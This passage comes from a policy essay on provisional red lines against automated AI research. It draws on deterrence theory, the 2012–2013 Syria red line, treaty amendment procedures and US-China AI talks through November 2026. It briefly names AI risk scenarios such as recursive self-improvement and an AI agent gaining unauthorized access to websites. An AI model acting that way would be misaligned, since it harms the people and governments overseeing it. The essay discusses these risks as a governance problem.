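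The best argument against provisional thresholds is that a rival that expects the line to move has a reason to push against it. Each revision then looks as if the deterring state has backed down from a threat it never meant to carry out. The state can foresee this, so it may keep a threshold it knows to be wrong, which defeats the purpose of making the threshold provisional.

The American strategist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to think that numerical limits are especially vulnerable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he discussed why armies in the Second World War did without poison gas instead of settling on some limited use of it. Two enemies can arrive at "no gas" without talking, but "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. A threshold on task length is like "some gas" because, once it has moved from 2.5 months to four, four is no more natural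 a stopping place than five. The nearest equivalent to "no gas" would be a ban on AI research without human researchers, but a laboratory could get around that by keeping a few people on staff.

### What backing down does to a threat

Schelling also thought that a state's commitments depend on one another, so that retreating from one line weakens all the others. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he defended the Korean War largely because it preserved Soviet expectations of how the United States would behave elsewhere.

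Later scholars doubted that a state loses credibility by backing down. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argued that leaders tend to explain a rival's retreat by its circumstances rather than its character, so a state that backs down seldom gets a reputation for weakness among its enemies. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), found that leaders in a crisis judge a threat mainly by the other side's present power and interests. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. According to Press, American and British officials took his threats no less seriously afterward, because Soviet power was growing.

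Later evidence partly supports Schelling. *Revisiting Reputation* (Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, 2015) compared many disputes statistically and found that states that had backed down faced more challenges afterward. The size of the effect is uncertain because states that back down may also be weaker in ways the data don't capture.

Even if Press is right, a revision can weaken a threat to stop automated AI research. A rival that looks at interests has to judge how dangerous the deterring state thinks the research is, which it cannot observe directly. When the state loosens its threshold, it suggests that it is less worried. This does no harm if the state really is less worried, but the rival may also infer that the state will not fight over the new line either.

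### The Syrian red line

The best-known recent retreat from a stated red line concerned chemical weapons in Syria. On 20 August 2012, President Barack Obama said that a red line for the United States would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He did not say what quantity would cross the line or what he would do in response.

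In April 2013, the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The White House took another seven weeks to state this firmly, and then promised military support to the Syrian opposition. On 21 August, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. The United States prepared to strike. But the British Parliament voted against joining, and on 31 August Obama announced that he would first ask Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get.

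Congress never had to decide, because on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty that bans them and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

Critics say the episode did lasting damage. Chuck Hagel, Obama's defense secretary at the time, later said it had hurt the credibility of the president's word. Some also link it to Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. Obama told *The Atlantic* in 2016 that he was proud of the decision, and pointed out that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 while the United States had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq. Frank Harvey and John Mitton disagree with both sides in *Fighting for Credibility* (2016). They think reputation matters, and that Syria gave up its stockpile because earlier American uses of force had made the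 threat believable.

The link to Crimea is weak, since Russia's interest there was so much greater than America's that it might have acted anyway. The evidence from Syria itself is more troubling. The threat led Syria to surrender most of its chemical stockpile without a strike, but it did not stop the attacks. Syria did not have to surrender chlorine, because it has many ordinary uses. International inspectors found that attackers used it there in 2014, and the United States did not respond with force. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people, and President Trump ordered a missile strike within three days.

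Obama kept his threshold, but ten days after Syria crossed it, when most observers expected a strike, he changed how the United States would decide whether to attack. A government could avoid this mistake by setting its procedure in advance. If American law had required a vote in Congress before any strike, Syria might have doubted the threat from the start, but asking for the vote would not have looked like a retreat.

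### Committing to the rule instead of the number

A state can stake its reputation on the rule for revising its red line and leave the line itself free to change. In its strictest form, the rule would be a formula. The state could publish the calculation from the earlier worked example, which sets the line from the danger level, the response time and the doubling time, and promise to follow it. If progress slowed, the line would loosen, and the rival could calculate the new threshold itself. Only a change that did not fit the formula would damage the state's credibility.

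In the earlier model of the decision to enforce, this lowers K, the credibility a state loses if it doesn't respond when a rival crosses its line. Announcing a line is therefore worthwhile even if the line is less likely to deter the rival.

A rival that suspects the rule serves its opponent will look for inputs the opponent controls, and this rule has several. The deterring state estimates the danger level and its own response time, and its companies supply most of the data on how fast AI improves. If American companies kept their best models private, measured progress would slow and the formula would loosen just when those companies were closest to the line. Beijing could not tell whether they had done so on purpose, and the United States would have the same suspicion about China.

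Both governments already interpret each other this way. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter American controls to follow. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* reports that in September, when an AI researcher's warning set off an American debate about safety, the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The article also reports that senior American officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement with China.

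A revision rule could survive some of this suspicion if it bound both governments and they agreed on it before either was near the line. It would also need to freeze the threshold during a dispute, so that neither side could loosen it between a suspected crossing and the end of the response. A government that wrote the rule alone would have trouble convincing anyone. President Trump revoked the American reporting threshold for large training runs by signing an order, and a rival would expect the next president to be able to revoke a revision rule the same way.

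### Publishing the evidence that would move the line

A state can also announce beforehand what evidence would lead it to revise the threshold. It might say that it will loosen the threshold if studies show that AI research gets harder faster than the automated workforce grows, and tighten it if they show the opposite. The rival would then have a reason to expect a change when the studies came out.

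There is some evidence that explaining a reversal helps. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, gave Americans hypothetical scenarios in which a president threatened force and then backed down. People judged him less harshly if he said new information had changed his mind. But they were judging their own president, and a rival government has more reason to call the explanation an excuse.

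To a suspicious rival, the source of evidence matters more than its content. The best data on automated research come from American companies' own reports, and a Chinese official would have no reason to accept a threshold revised on the basis of those figures. Evidence about a rival's laboratories often comes from spies, and publishing it would reveal how the government got it.

The state could choose evidence that both sides can check, such as tests on publicly available models or experiments that each country repeats in its own laboratories. Such evidence lags behind the best private systems, so it is safer grounds for tightening a threshold than for loosening one. A public model that performs well shows that the ability exists, but private models may have abilities that public ones lack.

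### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

A rival has less to gain by pushing a state that cannot easily loosen its threshold. Under MIRI's draft treaty, emergency changes lapse after thirty days without approval. A stricter treaty might keep a tightening in force until both governments agreed to reverse it, and might allow a loosening only after a waiting period.

The main weakness is that the two sides are not equally far from the line. If American laboratories are ahead, a tighter line stops them first, and China could demand one whenever it fell behind. Americans who suspected this would see the easy route to tightening as a way for China to hold them back. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that China appeared more willing to discuss an agreement as it seemed to fall behind. In the same article, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security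 doubted that Beijing would want a negotiated solution while at a disadvantage. If Chan is right, American officials will distrust even well-founded Chinese proposals for tightening.

One way around this is to let each state tighten the limits on its own laboratories at any time, but require shared evidence before those tighter limits bind the other state. A state then has no reason to fear its rival's caution, though it also gains less protection from it.

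Tightening a line also requires a notice period, so that the rival can comply before the state enforces the new line. If the state needs five months to respond and gives two months' notice, it has to plan for seven. If the danger level is six-month projects and project length doubles every four months, the line would have to sit at about 1.8 months instead of 2.5. And if governments know that a line will be hard to loosen, they are likely to set it too high at the start, which makes a late error more likely.

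### Letting limited responses show where the line is

Delaney thinks that early, limited sabotage can show a rival where the line is and that the threat is not another bluff. A state that had just moved its threshold could do the same to show that it would enforce the new one.

However, Delaney also observes that cyberattacks between the powers are already normal, while physical strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior. The mild responses are therefore the least likely to stand out. A Chinese attack on an American training run would be one of many Chinese intrusions, and unless Beijing explained it, American officials might well take it for ordinary theft. If Beijing did explain it, the Americans would find and fix the weakness it had used.

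A rival that already suspects its opponent will probably see sabotage as an attempt to win the race, and the opponent will find that hard to refute if its own laboratories keep working.

A revision also changes the meaning of earlier responses. If China disrupts a project at 2.5 months and later moves its threshold to four months, its action and its statement contradict each other. If the Americans trust the action, the revision has no effect. If they trust the statement, the earlier disruption is no longer useful as a demonstration. China could reduce the confusion by saying, at the time of the disruption, which version of the threshold it was enforcing.

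Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that these threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. He gets this figure by multiplying his guesses at the probabilities that China will expect to lose everything to an American superintelligence, that it will act on this, and that the United States will then back down. He adds that if such a standoff did come about, it would need verification to last, because a government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying is tempted to defect first.

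Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar conclusion for MIRI. They think a threat of sabotage keeps AI development slow only while rivals can observe and sabotage each other's projects, which requires security that keeps out terrorists but not foreign spies. They think both visibility and the means of sabotage are probably high at present, because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change. All four replies to the objection also depend on that visibility, since a rival that cannot observe what triggered a revision has to trust its opponent's account.

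### Treaties that change their own limits

Governments have changed technical limits without losing credibility by first agreeing on the procedure for changing them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward from 2000 to 1996.

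They could do this quickly because Article 2 separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers. Members must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. An adjustment takes effect six months after official notice and binds every member, including those that opposed it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The 1990 adjustments, adopted on 29 June, were in force by 7 March 1991. The Kigali Amendment, adopted in October 2016 to add a new family of chemicals, did not take effect until January 2019.

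The protocol also specifies where the evidence comes from. At least every four years, the members must reassess the limits using reports from expert panels, which they appoint before anyone knows what the panels will find. The adjustments have mostly tightened the limits, and any member may adopt stricter ones than the protocol requires.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined in 2013, has a faster procedure on paper. Its annexes list the chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. When a member proposes a technical change to a list, the executive council has 90 days to recommend for or against it. If the council favors the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes without a vote and takes effect 180 days after members are notified. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

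The members first used this to expand the lists after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the lists did not include. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents on 16 October 2018. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, proposed its own list. The full conference adopted both proposals, Russia's in revised form, by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal.

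The table compares these times with the five months a state needed to respond in the earlier example. It shows how much longer the tasks AI can complete would become in each case.

| Procedure | Time | Growth if the doubling time is 7 months | If it is 4 months | If it is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state's response to a crossing | 5 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Either treaty's procedure at its quickest, if members use the full waiting periods | About 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
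| Montreal Protocol, 1990 adjustments, including the six months' notice | About 14 months | 4 | 12 | 29 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 2018–2020 | About 20 months | 7 | 30 | 107 |

No existing version of the convention's procedure is fast enough for a threshold on AI research. But much of the delay gave factories and inspectors time they needed, and two governments with a few dozen laboratories between them would need less. A version with two weeks for expert review, two weeks for objections and a month's notice would take two months.

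The Montreal Protocol's voting rule is harder to copy. Because nearly 200 countries belong, the protocol can bind a member to an adjustment it opposed. Between two rivals, an objection from either blocks any change. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, let a joint commission change technical details, but only if the change did not affect either side's substantive rights. Changing a red line would affect such rights. Washington and Beijing could instead agree at the outset on a schedule of future changes, as the 2015 agreement with Iran did for limits on uranium enrichment, but they would have to know the right schedule years ahead.

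The Novichok case is still encouraging, because two governments that accused each other of lying about a poisoning agreed on a technical change. It probably helped that Russia's own list passed on the same day, so neither side had simply accepted its opponent's rule. The convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so Novichoks were illegal as weapons throughout the 20 months of argument. The delay affected only declarations and inspections. A threshold for automated research without a similar general ban behind it would leave a gap while the governments argued.

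### Where Washington and Beijing stood in December 2026

The two governments have a forum where they could discuss such a rule, but they have not said they will. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in May that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing to hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the two sides were supposed to meet at least once before Xi's return visit in September, but that this now looked entirely unlikely.

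The September summit produced two short official texts. According to the Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Neither text defines an incident or mentions automated AI research. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", while Xi said at the White House that AI development should always remain under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication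 channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest public account of what the talks might cover. He mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also listed pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions as American agenda items. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary listed none of these. Pre-release checks would miss a system that a company uses only for its own research.

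The incident channel also needs a threshold for reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He expected one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would include accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research. Her trigger comes closest to a red line for automated AI research, but it would not cover recursive self-improvement that went as its developers planned. By mid-November, EconoTimes had found no public statement of what either side had to report, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert.

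Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Earlier that day, Trump had told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

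Trump went further the same day and said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Trump had previously argued that regulation would help China, and he explained his new position by saying that the technology "may be too super". That could cover automated research, but he did not say so.

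Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign datacenters. Bessent said afterward that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official who suspected that any American limit was meant to preserve that lead would have found some support in the remark.

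Some people outside government have asked for more. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that the United States should seek mutual monitoring to ensure neither country builds self-improving AI. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

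Six months passed between the May agreement to talk and the meeting in Shenzhen. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown almost threefold in that time. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government appears to have put automated AI research on the agenda.
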